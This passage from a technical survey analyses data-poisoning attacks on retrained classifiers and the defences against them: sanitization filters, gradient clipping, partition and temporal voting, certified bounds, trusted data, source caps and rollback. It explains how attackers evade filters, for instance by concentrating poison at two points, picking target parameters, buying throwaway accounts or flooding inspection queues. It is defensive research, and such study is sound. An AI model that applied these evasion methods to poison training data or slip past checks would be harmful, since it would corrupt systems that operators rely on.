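A year later, the same three researchers tested five filters against attacks designed to evade them (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*). Each filter removed 5% of each class. Two were the sphere and the slab. The other three removed, respectively, points that a first model fitted badly, points far from their five nearest neighbours, and points outside the main directions in which the data varies.

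With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, the best attack raised the error on the Enron spam data from 3% to 24%, and on the film reviews from 12% to 29%, whichever filter the operator used. The attacker knew the training method, the clean data and the test set. One technique was to concentrate the poison at only two locations. A point with many copies nearby easily passes a nearest-neighbour test, and Koh and colleagues proved that for a two-class linear model, two locations are as effective as many.

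An attacker can also defeat the filter that removes badly fitted points by first picking harmful target parameters, then choosing poison that fits them well. The poison has a low loss once training has moved the model to those parameters. One version of this attack reached 17% error on the spam data in 27 seconds on an ordinary processor, while an attack that followed the gradient of the test loss took 286 minutes with a graphics card. Lu and colleagues later used a similar method of choosing target parameters first, but without filters.

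Without the sphere filter, the attacker could move the model any distance. The slab and loss filters each reduced the error by a few percentage points on some datasets. The nearest-neighbour filter and the filter based on directions of variation made no difference. The loss filter worked much better when the attacker guessed wrong about the operator's loss function or training algorithm, so keeping these secret may help.

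These results are consistent with the certificate. Steinhardt and colleagues could not certify the two text datasets, and the new attacks had no appreciable effect on the digits, where the certificate was strong. The certificate is also limited to convex losses and assumes that the filter does not remove clean points that matter. Computing it requires the clean data, which an operator under attack does not have. An operator can use it to choose a filter on vetted past data, but it gives no guarantee for next month's batch.

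Koh and colleagues doubt that better outlier detection would solve the problem, because an attacker can shift the statistics of many natural distributions using points that each look typical. Suppose clean data follows a normal distribution with 1,000 independent features. A typical clean point lies about √1,000, or 32, standard deviations from the centre, in some random direction. If an attacker puts 3% of the data at a single point 32 standard deviations away, that point looks as typical as any other, but the mean moves by 0.95 standard deviations.

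Filters can work very well against a known attack. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) presents four filters against an attack that mixes real examples of one class and labels the mixtures as the other class. The poisoned points form a tight cluster, so one filter flags points that are unusually close to their neighbours, the reverse of the usual test. Two of the four filters scored perfectly on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. An attacker who knew about the filter could presumably spread the points out.

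### Rejection on negative impact

Nelson and colleagues proposed another kind of filter, rejection on negative impact, in 2008 and tested it on a spam filter. For each new point, the operator trains one model on a small set of trusted data and another on the same set plus that point. If the second model is significantly different, the operator rejects the point.

For a model that is just a mean, this rule accepts only points within a sphere around the trusted centre. With 99 trusted points, a new point at distance a moves the mean by a/100, so a threshold of 0.01 radii on that movement rejects everything more than one radius away. The attacker cannot move this centre, so the limit for a fixed sphere applies, which is ν radii if the rule admits all the clean points.

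The test's main weakness is that it checks points one at a time. A poisoned point on the edge of the sphere moves the small trusted model by 0.01 radii and passes. Each of 1,000 copies would also pass, but together they can move the final model much further. An operator who compares only the two models' accuracy on trusted messages will also miss poison aimed at a scam that does not appear in those messages.

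This defense requires one extra training run per candidate, on a small dataset. It also discards clean points unlike the trusted data, which in a spam filter may be the new kinds of mail the filter should learn from. Koh and colleagues call it an open question whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without this loss.

### Limiting the pull of each point

Stronger regularisation lowers 2νG/λ, but it can also increase a poisoned model's error. When Koh and colleagues kept the poison fixed and raised the operator's penalty λ, the error of models protected by the sphere filter generally rose. A heavily penalised model is less able to fit a few odd points without fitting the rest badly. Robust training instead limits G, the pull of each point.

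The simplest method is to clip gradients. If an example's gradient is longer than a chosen limit, the training program shortens it to the limit. For linear models with a convex loss, the limit replaces G in the bound, whatever input or label the attacker sends. Clipping therefore also gives a bound for least-squares models, which a single point could otherwise move arbitrarily far. Another method is trimming, which leaves out the most extreme points. The median trims the most, keeping only the middle one or two values.

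These methods are easiest to compare when estimating the centre of normally distributed data. In the table, shifts are in standard deviations, and the attacker may put poison anywhere. The last column shows how much more data each method needs, when nobody attacks, to be as precise as the mean.

| Method | Poison it tolerates | Largest shift, ν = 1% | Largest shift, ν = 10% | Extra clean data needed |
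|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | Unlimited | Unlimited | None |
| Mean with each pull clipped at 1.345 | Below 50% | 0.017 | 0.18 | 5% |
| Mean without the top and bottom 10% | Up to 10% | 0.016 | 0.21 | 6% |
| Median | Below 50% | 0.013 | 0.14 | 57% |

Clipping looks like the best trade-off here. It loses little precision and, unlike trimming, does not fail suddenly at 10%. The figures assume a normal distribution.

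An operator can trim by loss, choosing the model that best fits some share 1 − t of the training points and ignoring the rest. If some model fits all the clean data and t is at least the adversary's share ν, that model fits at least 1 − t of the points perfectly. The chosen model then misses at most a share t of all points, so its error on the clean training data is at most t/(1 − ν). With t = ν = 10%, this bound is 11.1%, the same as Kearns and Li's limit. The operator has to set t without knowing ν, and if t is larger than ν, trimming also discards clean data, probably rare but legitimate examples that the model fits badly.

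Finding the best subset exactly is computationally hard, so in practice operators train on everything, drop the points with the highest loss and train again. The attack on the loss filter exploits this procedure, because the poison has already shaped the first model. Koh and colleagues also consider bounded losses, which would limit the influence of any one point. Such losses are not convex, so an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum.

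These methods get worse as the number of features grows. If the operator takes the median of each feature separately, an attacker with 10% of the data can shift every median by 0.14 standard deviations at once. With d features, the total displacement is 0.14√d standard deviations, which is 1.4 for 100 features and 14 for 10,000. Clipping has a similar problem because ordinary points lie about √d standard deviations from the centre, and the limit has to be loose enough to preserve their influence.

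Estimators from theoretical computer science avoid the factor of √d, under assumptions about the clean data. This is possible because poison that shifts the mean also raises the variance in the direction of the shift. In the attack with 1,000 features, no single poisoned point stands out, but together the poisoned points raise the variance along one direction from 1 to about 30. In general, a share ν of poison that shifts the mean by δ adds δ²(1 − ν)/ν to the variance in that direction. An operator can look for the direction with the highest variance, remove the points furthest out along it, and repeat until no direction has a variance above, say, 1.2. If the clean data keeps its variance of 1, 3% of poison can then shift the mean by at most 0.08, however many features there are.

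The operator has to know the approximate variance of the clean data and needs many more points than features, because with too few points, chance alone will produce directions with high variance. Koh and colleagues report that other researchers have adapted the approach to classifiers and that the resulting algorithm appeared more robust than many older ones. They suggest trying to attack it next.

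### Voting among models trained on separate data

Filtering and robust training produce a single model that every surviving point can influence. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead divides the training data into k partitions, trains one model on each, and predicts the class with the most votes. A fixed function of each point's content determines its partition, so an inserted point changes only one partition and at most one vote.

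Suppose there are 250 partitions, and for some message 155 models vote "spam" and 95 vote "legitimate", a lead of 60.

1. The worst that one inserted point can do is to turn a "spam" vote into a "legitimate" one, which cuts the lead by two.
2. After 30 inserted points, the lead is zero and the vote stands at 125 each.
3. If the rule for ties favours "spam", the verdict is still "spam", so the certificate is 30 points. If ties go the other way, it is 29.

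Deleting a point also affects one partition. Altering a point counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the altered point may land in a different partition, so the same lead covers only 15 alterations. The certificate applies to each input separately, which makes it useful against attacks on a single file or message. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains, the certificate also covers inputs with a trigger, provided the trigger does not already fool models trained without poison.

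More partitions allow larger leads but leave each model with less data. The table gives the number of insertions or deletions that the method certified for at least half of the test images.

| Data | Partitions | Accuracy without an attack | Insertions or deletions certified for half the images | As a share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 0.75% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 0.85% |
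| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 0.010% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 0.051% |

The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is severe compared with the network that Lu and colleagues attacked, which had 95% accuracy on clean data. If each partition holds s points, the certified share can never exceed 1/(2s), even if every model votes the same way. With 200 images per partition, that limit is 0.25%. Training 250 models took about two and a half hours on one graphics card, and the models can train in parallel, but the operator has to run all 250 on every new input.

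The method does much better if an attacker can only change labels. In Levine and Feizi's version, every model learns features from all the training images without their labels, but uses only the labels in its own partition. With 1,000 partitions, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 89.0%, and the predictions for half the test images were certified against up to 392 changed labels. This assumes that the unlabelled inputs are clean, which is a poor fit for a spam filter because spammers supply some of its inputs.

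Later work has improved on the basic scheme without replacing it. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each training point in several voters to enlarge the certificate. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) proposes a method for classifiers with only a few training examples and still uses partition voting as a baseline.

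A voting certificate can also cover a series of retrainings, provided that each point stays in its partition. If the operator refits on a three-month window and the attacker inserts five points a month, only 15 count against the certificate of 30. If each model instead continues from its own previous parameters, every point ever admitted counts, and the attacker reaches 30 in six months. The certificate holds for any choice of points, so it also covers an attacker who adapts to the model. But it requires an admission rule that does not depend on the current models. Otherwise one poisoned point could change which clean points are admitted, and so affect many partitions at once.

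### Bounds on every step of training

Some certificates leave the training method as it is and calculate how far poison could move the trained model. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) tracked a lower and an upper limit on every parameter during training. At each step, their program calculates the range of gradients each example could have within those limits, adds the largest effect that n poisoned points in the batch could have, and widens the limits to match. If every model within the final limits gives an input the same label, no attack of that size can change that label. When the attacker can insert arbitrary points, the method needs gradient clipping. In the tests, the clipping level that gave the better guarantee also reduced accuracy on clean data.

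The limits can widen much faster than the true range. In a model with one parameter, clean data at 0, 10% poison between −1 and 1, and a step size of 0.1, the true parameter never leaves the range from −0.1 to 0.1. But the program combines the lowest possible parameter with the gradient at the highest, although no model can be at both ends at once. Without new poison, the true range would shrink at each step, but the program's range would still grow by 10%. After 10 steps the program's range is ±0.16, while the true range is ±0.065. After 50 steps the program's range is ±11.6. Sosnin and colleagues accordingly found that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

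If an operator updates the model from its previous parameters, the calculation for the next retraining has to start from the whole range of parameters the last calculation ended with, so the looseness of that range carries over too. It doesn't carry over if the operator refits from a fixed starting point.

The strongest classification result came from scans of the retina. The team pretrained a small convolutional network without the rarest disease, then added scans of that disease and trained only the final dense layer. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them of the new disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the pretrained model until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans in each batch, or 10%. On MNIST with 32 features, the method never certified more than partition voting with 3,000 models did. It needs far less computation, though:

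| Task | What the team trained | Seconds per step with bounds | Seconds per step without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household power use | Small fully connected network | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| MNIST digits | Classifier on 32 features | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Retinal scans | Final dense layer | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Steering a car from video | Final dense layers | 53 | 42 |

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) tighten these limits in *Abstract Gradient Training* by treating several training steps as one optimisation problem. The problem grows with the network, the batch and the number of steps, so they also describe a version that covers only the most recent steps at a time.

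Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, put the attacker's choices, all of training and the final test into a single optimization problem. Solving it gives both the worst possible attack and an exact certificate. The models had one linear layer and were trained on 80 to 320 points, and each run had an hour on eight processor threads. On 100 points in two interlocking half-moons, the solver proved the optimum only when the attacker could flip at most five labels. For more flips, it still gave a valid bound, but not an exact one. The older, faster methods could not guarantee any accuracy above zero in any of these settings.

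The exact certificate holds for one set of starting parameters and one order of the data. It also assumes that the attacker replaces points without changing the positions of the others, so it does not directly cover an attacker who shifts the later batches by adding points.

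## Trusted data, source limits and checks in the retraining loop

Filters and robust training limit the damage within one retraining. An operator can also act between retrainings to limit drift. For a sphere retrained in batches, each round turns a displacement of D into ν(D + 1), where ν is the attacker's share of the training data. Limits on sources lower ν, trusted data pulls the sphere toward a position the attacker cannot change, and caps restrict how large D can get before a person reviews the model.

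### Limits on each source

Bursztein, writing about Google's defences, advises operators to prevent any small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. Operators can cap the number of examples each user contributes, or give less weight to each additional example from the same user.

Suppose 5,000 users each report two messages, and one attacker's account reports 2,500. The attacker's share is 20%, enough to move the sphere's centre by up to 0.25 radii. With a cap of five reports per account, the share falls to 0.05%. If the operator instead counts an account's kth report as 1/k of a report, the attacker's 2,500 reports count as 8.4, and the share is 0.11%.

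The attacker can respond by opening more accounts. Restoring the 20% share takes 500 accounts under the cap, or about 820 accounts sending five reports each under the decaying weights. Many platforms try to limit accounts by texting a code to a phone number, but services sell throwaway numbers, typically for less than 30 US cents each, according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). Min (2025) reports a lowest price of 8 cents in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds*. At those prices, phone numbers for 500 accounts cost between $40 and $150.

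A limit per account therefore raises the attacker's costs but does not cap ν. The increase depends on the country. The University of Cambridge, whose researchers collected the prices, reports that verifying a fake account for use in the US or UK costs almost as little as in Russia. Verification is expensive in Japan and Australia because of SIM costs and photo ID rules. Limits also create demand for fake accounts. Bursztein considers the widespread use of rate limits a major reason for the black market in accounts and IP addresses.

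A cap can increase the attacker's share ν, because it also removes data from honest users who report a lot. If an attacker spreads 1,000 points over enough accounts to stay under the cap, and the cap removes 2,000 of 9,000 clean points, ν rises from 10% to 12.5%.

### Delay and provenance

Holding new data back for a week reduces ν if the operator can find fake accounts in the meantime and delete what they sent. Otherwise, the same poison arrives a week later. Suppose investigators identify half of the attacker's remaining accounts each week and delete their data. After two weeks a quarter of the poison is left, so the odds fall from 0.111 to 0.028, and the limit on drift falls with them. However, the model is then always two weeks behind, which is too slow for spam campaigns that change by the hour.

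Provenance checks record where each point came from and whether anyone has altered it since. The US National Security Agency and partner agencies give official guidance on this in *AI Data Security* (2025). The law firm Willkie (2025) lists encryption, digital signatures and provenance tracking among its recommendations. A signature stops an attacker from editing data in transit or in storage, but the attacker considered here only adds points, and can sign poisoned points as easily as honest users sign theirs. Against this attacker, provenance records are mainly useful because they let the operator enforce limits per source and, after exposing a source, remove everything it ever sent.

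### Trusted data in every round

Suppose the operator gives a vetted set of examples a fixed weight β in every retraining and gives the newly admitted data the remaining 1 − β. The vetted examples are exempt from the admission rule, and their average is the original centre, at 0.

1. The new data averages ν(D + 1), as before.
2. The trusted data averages 0, so the new centre lies at (1 − β)ν(D + 1).
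3. The centre stops moving when D = (1 − β)ν(D + 1).

For a sphere of radius r, the limit on the distance moved is therefore

(1 − β)νr / (1 − (1 − β)ν).

If a fraction β of the training data is trusted, the attacker's share in the formula for the displacement limit falls from ν to (1 − β)ν. At β = 0.5 and ν = 0.1, this lowers the limit from 0.111 to 0.053 radii. At the same β, the critical fraction for the WebDAV exploit, the hardest of the targets that Kloft and Laskov measured, doubles from 15.2% to 30.4%. An attacker who supplies all of the new data can move the centre by at most (1 − β)/β radii, which is one radius at β = 0.5, whereas without trusted data there is no limit on how far this attacker can move it.

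The price is that the model also resists real change. Suppose the clean data moves to a new average while the trusted data stays where it was. With β = 0.5 and ν = 0.1, new clean data has 45% of the weight and trusted data 50%. The poison always lies one radius ahead of the centre, wherever that is, so it does not affect the balance between the other two. The centre follows 45/95, or 47%, of the real shift. In general it follows a share

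F = (1 − β)(1 − ν) / (1 − (1 − β)ν).

| Weight of trusted data β | Limit on the attacker's displacement, ν = 10% | Share of a real shift followed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 89% |
| 0.25 | 0.081 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 47% |
| 0.75 | 0.026 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 9% |

The second column is always F times the original limit, ν/(1 − ν). Trusted data thus reduces false and real change by the same factor, whatever the value of β. A source limit that cut ν from 10% to 5% would also lower the attacker's limit to 0.053, but the model would still follow real change in full.

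Trusted data helps more when the detector rejects clean points on its far side, because the trusted points there keep pulling the centre back. In the one-dimensional example with evenly spread clean data, an attacker with 25% of the new data pushed the centre away without limit. If trusted data has half of the weight, the centre settles at 0.20 radii, and even a weight of 0.1 is just enough to stop it, at 0.88 radii. With 10% poison, a weight of 0.5 lowers the limit from 0.255 to 0.071 radii, a larger cut than in the table.

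A small trusted set has to be very clean. If 200 vetted messages together carry the same weight as 10,000 new ones, each vetted message counts as much as 50 new ones, so a bad message that passes vetting counts as much as 50 bad new ones.

### How old trusted data can get

Trusted data does harm when the clean data has moved too far from it. Let Δ be the distance, in radii, that the clean average has moved since the vetting. Compared with training on new data alone, adding trusted data reduces the attacker's displacement by (1 − F)ν/(1 − ν) radii but adds a lag of (1 − F)Δ. In the worst case, the clean data has moved directly away from the attacker's target, so the lag adds to the attacker's displacement. Trusted data then does more harm than good once Δ exceeds the poisoning odds, ν/(1 − ν), whatever the value of β.

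With 10% poison, trusted data can stop helping once the clean average has moved 0.111 radii, which takes about 11 months at 0.01 radii a month. If the real change is at right angles to the attack, the two errors combine to less than their sum, and at β = 0.5 trusted data helps until Δ reaches 0.186 radii. An operator who faces less poison has to refresh the trusted data more often, because old data has less damage to prevent.

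Real data ages unevenly. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, trained classifiers to sort HuffPost headlines into 41 news categories and tested each on the month after its training data ended. They compared training on the latest month with training on longer periods:

| Category | Accuracy, latest month only | Accuracy, latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All headlines | 54.1% | 53.2% |
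| World news | 59.0% | 25.6% |
| Politics | 62.1% | 54.0% |
| Travel | 52.3% | 62.3% |
| College | 42.3% | 57.3% |

Overall accuracy hardly changes, but accuracy on world news falls by more than half. This may be partly because most categories appeared on the site in only some of the months. For travel and college, having more examples helped accuracy more than their age hurt it. An operator could therefore set a different age limit for each kind of input, but would need accuracy figures for each kind.

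### Tests and caps before deployment

Bursztein recommends testing each retrained model before launch on a "golden dataset" of curated attacks and normal content, which the model must classify accurately. The operator has to break the results down by type of attack, because an overall score can fail to show a jump in evasion, as it did in Košťál and Jureček's experiment. The test also cannot cover scams missing from the dataset.

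Bursztein also suggests comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, for example in a "dark launch", where the new model runs alongside the old one but its verdicts have no effect. The operator could then reject any model that changes more than, say, 1% of verdicts. An attacker can dilute this measure by sending harmless traffic on which both models agree, and doubling the traffic this way makes a 2% change look like 1%. Comparing the models on a fixed set of inputs avoids that problem, but the set, like trusted data, goes out of date.

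A cap on each round does not stop steady drift. If every round changes the verdict on a different 1% of inputs, every round passes, and after 20 rounds the model differs from the original on 20% of them. Drift also builds up in a sphere whose centre may move at most 0.01 radii per round. An attacker with enough of the data can reach the WebDAV target, 0.179 radii away, in 18 rounds. An attacker with 10% of the data still ends up near 0.111 radii, but the cap lengthens the attack from two or three rounds to about a dozen. If the operator discards every update that breaks the cap, an attacker can also send enough poison to block all updates, as with the false-alarm stop.

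A cap on the centre's total movement from a reference model is much stronger. If the centre must stay within 0.05 radii of the reference, none of the 20 exploits that Kloft and Laskov measured can be accepted as normal, because the nearest was 0.058 radii outside the boundary. This holds for any share of poison and any attack strategy, provided the reference model was clean.

Real change in the data will eventually use up a cap on the model's total movement from a reference, and the operator then has to choose a new reference. If this happens automatically, the cap no longer limits movement over the long run. With a 5% cap and a new reference every five rounds, the model can still move 20% in 20 rounds. The cap works only if someone vets each new reference by a method that does not depend on the current model.

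### Rolling back

When an operator discovers an attack, the simplest response is to go back to an earlier model. This undoes the shift in the decision boundary only if the operator also deals with the affected data and later models. If the poison is still in a twelve-month training window, the next retraining will bring the shift back. If the poisoned model chose or labelled the recent data, that data is suspect even where the attacker sent none of it. If the operator updates each model from the previous one's parameters, the first poisoned model and every model after it have to be discarded. Records of each point's source and arrival date make this cleanup possible, but going back also loses what the model had correctly learned since.

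An operator can also roll back on a schedule without waiting for an alarm. If the detector that removes an average point has a window of n points and returns to a vetted state after every n arrivals, the attacker has to reach the target between resets. This raises the critical fraction for the WebDAV exploit from 15.2% to 25.4%. Without an attack, such a detector picks up 63% of a real shift before each reset, then loses it unless the operator has vetted a newer state.

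### Voting over time periods

Wang and Feizi argue that a guarantee against a fixed number of poisoned points is of little use, because an attacker can often add as many points as they like. They instead limit the attack in time, using its "earliness" (how long before the end of data collection it began) and its "duration" (the time from its first poisoned point to its last). They assume that the attacker cannot directly set a point's date. An attacker can delay a clean point, by blocking an upload and posting it again later, but cannot backdate one.

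Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains one classifier on each period's data, such as a month's, and lets the latest k classifiers vote. It resembles partition voting with the partitions ordered by time. Suppose 24 monthly models classify a message. The four newest vote "legitimate", the other 20 vote "spam", and ties go to "spam".

1. An attack that began at most 12 months ago can have affected only the 12 newest models. The 12 older ones all say "spam", so the verdict holds.
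2. An attack of limited duration could have hit any stretch of months. One that lasted eight months could have turned eight "spam" votes into "legitimate" ones, giving 12 votes each, so the verdict still holds. A nine-month attack could change it.

The number of poisoned points does not matter in either case. If the data may already contain poison, the calculation also gives the shortest time an attacker would have needed to produce the current verdict.

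The tests used 71 months of headlines, with monthly retraining, and measured accuracy on 91,329 headlines from the later months. With 24 classifiers voting, each trained on one month of data, the predictions for a sizable share of headlines were provably safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy was slightly below the 54.1% of a single model trained on the latest month. The operator trains one new classifier a month, and because all the classifiers used the same pretrained network to process the text, running 24 took little more computation than running one.

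Training each classifier on more months of data weakens the guarantee against long attacks. If each uses three months, one poisoned month ends up in the training data of three classifiers. Adding classifiers to the vote strengthens the guarantee, but the oldest ones are then further out of date.

The guarantee does not cover an attacker who poisons the data every month, since after a little over a year they have influenced most of the voters. A spammer who has been reporting messages for years has already reached that point, unlike one who must first buy accounts and let them age. As with partition voting, the guarantee also fails if the current models decide which data to admit. In Wang and Feizi's terms, if poison from January changes which clean points enter in June, the attack lasts six months, even if the attacker stopped after the first month.

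### Choosing between models by majority vote

Another way to limit each round is to use the data only to choose between two finished models. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) does this to adjust language models after their main training. In each round, a search program proposes a change to some of the parameters without using the data. In the version the paper analyses, s votes, each a user's preference or the result on one test question, then decide between two models. The program records only which model won, so b rounds can produce at most 2^b different final models, and an attacker cannot steer the program to a model of their own design.

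They also bound the chance that an attacker who alters up to m votes in every round changes the final model. Altered votes can change a round's result only if the clean count is within m votes of a tie. There are 2m + 1 such counts, each of them unlikely when s is large. The theorem as printed gives b(2m + 1)/√(2πs), but this is too low by a factor of two. Its proof puts the chance of any one count at no more than 1/√(2πs), which is 4.0% for 100 votes, while the chance of an exact 50–50 split is 8.0%. The bound should be

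2b(2m + 1)/√(2πs).

With a million votes, 100 of them altered, the bound is 16% for a single round. With the 7,473 training problems and 150 rounds used in many of the team's experiments, the bound is above 100% even if the attacker alters only one vote per round, so there is no guarantee. Lowering it to 5% would take about 52 million votes per round. The team's attack experiments tested whether training examples leak from the finished model, not whether poisoned data changes it.

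The bound is weak because it assumes that the two models are equally good, which is the case where an attacker gains least by switching them. If clean voters prefer the old model by 55% to 45%, the protection is much better. With 10,000 votes, an attacker who alters 300 gets the worse model adopted about 3 times in 100,000. To succeed half the time, they would have to alter about 500, or 5%. An operator could use such a vote to decide whether to replace the old classifier with a retrained one. The vote would not stop poison aimed at a scam that makes up 0.1% of mail, because the two models would get nearly the same number of votes.

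### When poison reaches the check

Checks that learn from incoming data can also be poisoned. Yang and colleagues tested this by retraining two drift detectors on the same poisoned files as the malware classifier. CADE compresses each file with an autoencoder and measures how far the result lies from the class average. Transcendent draws a boundary between the classes, either in the compressed space or in the classifier's last layer, and treats files far from the boundary as typical.

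With the smaller autoencoder, more poison could make the attacker's files stand out more to CADE, but in other settings it made them stand out less. On Windows files with the larger autoencoder, the anomaly score of malware carrying the attacker's pattern fell from 3.66 after 100 poisoned files to 1.88 after 1,000. On Android files, more poison raised the scores in most configurations with either autoencoder size. Poisoning can therefore help the attacker's files evade CADE, but not reliably, and an attacker who can't see the detector may not know whether more poison will help.

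Transcendent was easier to evade when it used the classifier's last layer than when it used a separate autoencoder. A change that moves malware deep into the classifier's "harmless" region also makes the malware look typical to a check that relies on the same layer. A check protects the operator better if it shares neither training data nor parameters with the model.

The experiments cover a single retraining and assume that every file added to the training set was poison. The team did not test an attack on the inspection step. The operator could inspect only 500 of the 6,212 new Windows files, so an attacker who uploaded 500 very unusual but harmless files could fill the inspection list, and no analyst would look at the malware. Limiting how many inspected files come from one source would help, as far as the operator can tell sources apart. Training the drift detector only on trusted data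 would keep the poison out of it, but the detector would then flag more and more ordinary files as software changes.

### Setting ν, β and the caps

An update rule that uses only the new points cannot distinguish a real change in the data from one faked by an attacker, and fitting those points more closely gives poisoned ones more influence over the model. To detect a false change, the operator needs other information, such as who sent the points, when they arrived, and whether independently vetted data has shifted in the same direction.

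ν is the hardest quantity to measure. An operator can audit a random sample of the admitted data, and if none of 300 points is poison, ν is below 1% with 95% confidence. But this bound covers only poison that the auditors recognise, and correctly labelled files carrying an attacker's pattern may look normal. The operator should also audit the most important families of inputs separately, because an attacker with 1% of all data can have half of the data in a small region. The operator could instead assume a value of ν based on the number of accounts a determined attacker could afford.

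The rate of real change is easier to estimate from successive vetted samples, but small changes require large samples. The average of N points is typically up to 1/√N radii from the true average, so detecting a movement of 0.01 radii in an unknown direction takes around 10,000 points. Far fewer are enough when the direction is known, such as towards a known exploit, because ordinary traffic varies little in any one direction.

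Finally, the operator needs the distance from the boundary to the nearest input that must stay outside it. Suppose that distance is 0.058 radii, as for the easiest of Kloft and Laskov's exploits, ν is at most 8%, and clean data moves 0.01 radii a month. With no trusted data, the attacker can reach 0.087 radii and succeed. With β = 0.5 and trusted data at most three months old, the attack contributes at most 0.042 radii and the lag 0.016, for a total of 0.057, so the exploit just fails. If the trusted data is a year old, the worst case is 0.104 radii, which is worse than with no trusted data.

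The cap on total movement does not depend on ν. It must be at least as large as the real change between one vetted reference and the next, or it will block legitimate updates. In the worst case, that change adds to the movement the cap allows, and the sum must stay below 0.058 radii. The real change between references must therefore stay below 0.029 radii, so the operator has to vet a new reference model slightly more often than every three months. The cap per round determines how much time the operator has to detect an attack. At 0.01 radii per round, an attacker needs at least six rounds to reach the exploit, which helps only if someone examines the model within that time.
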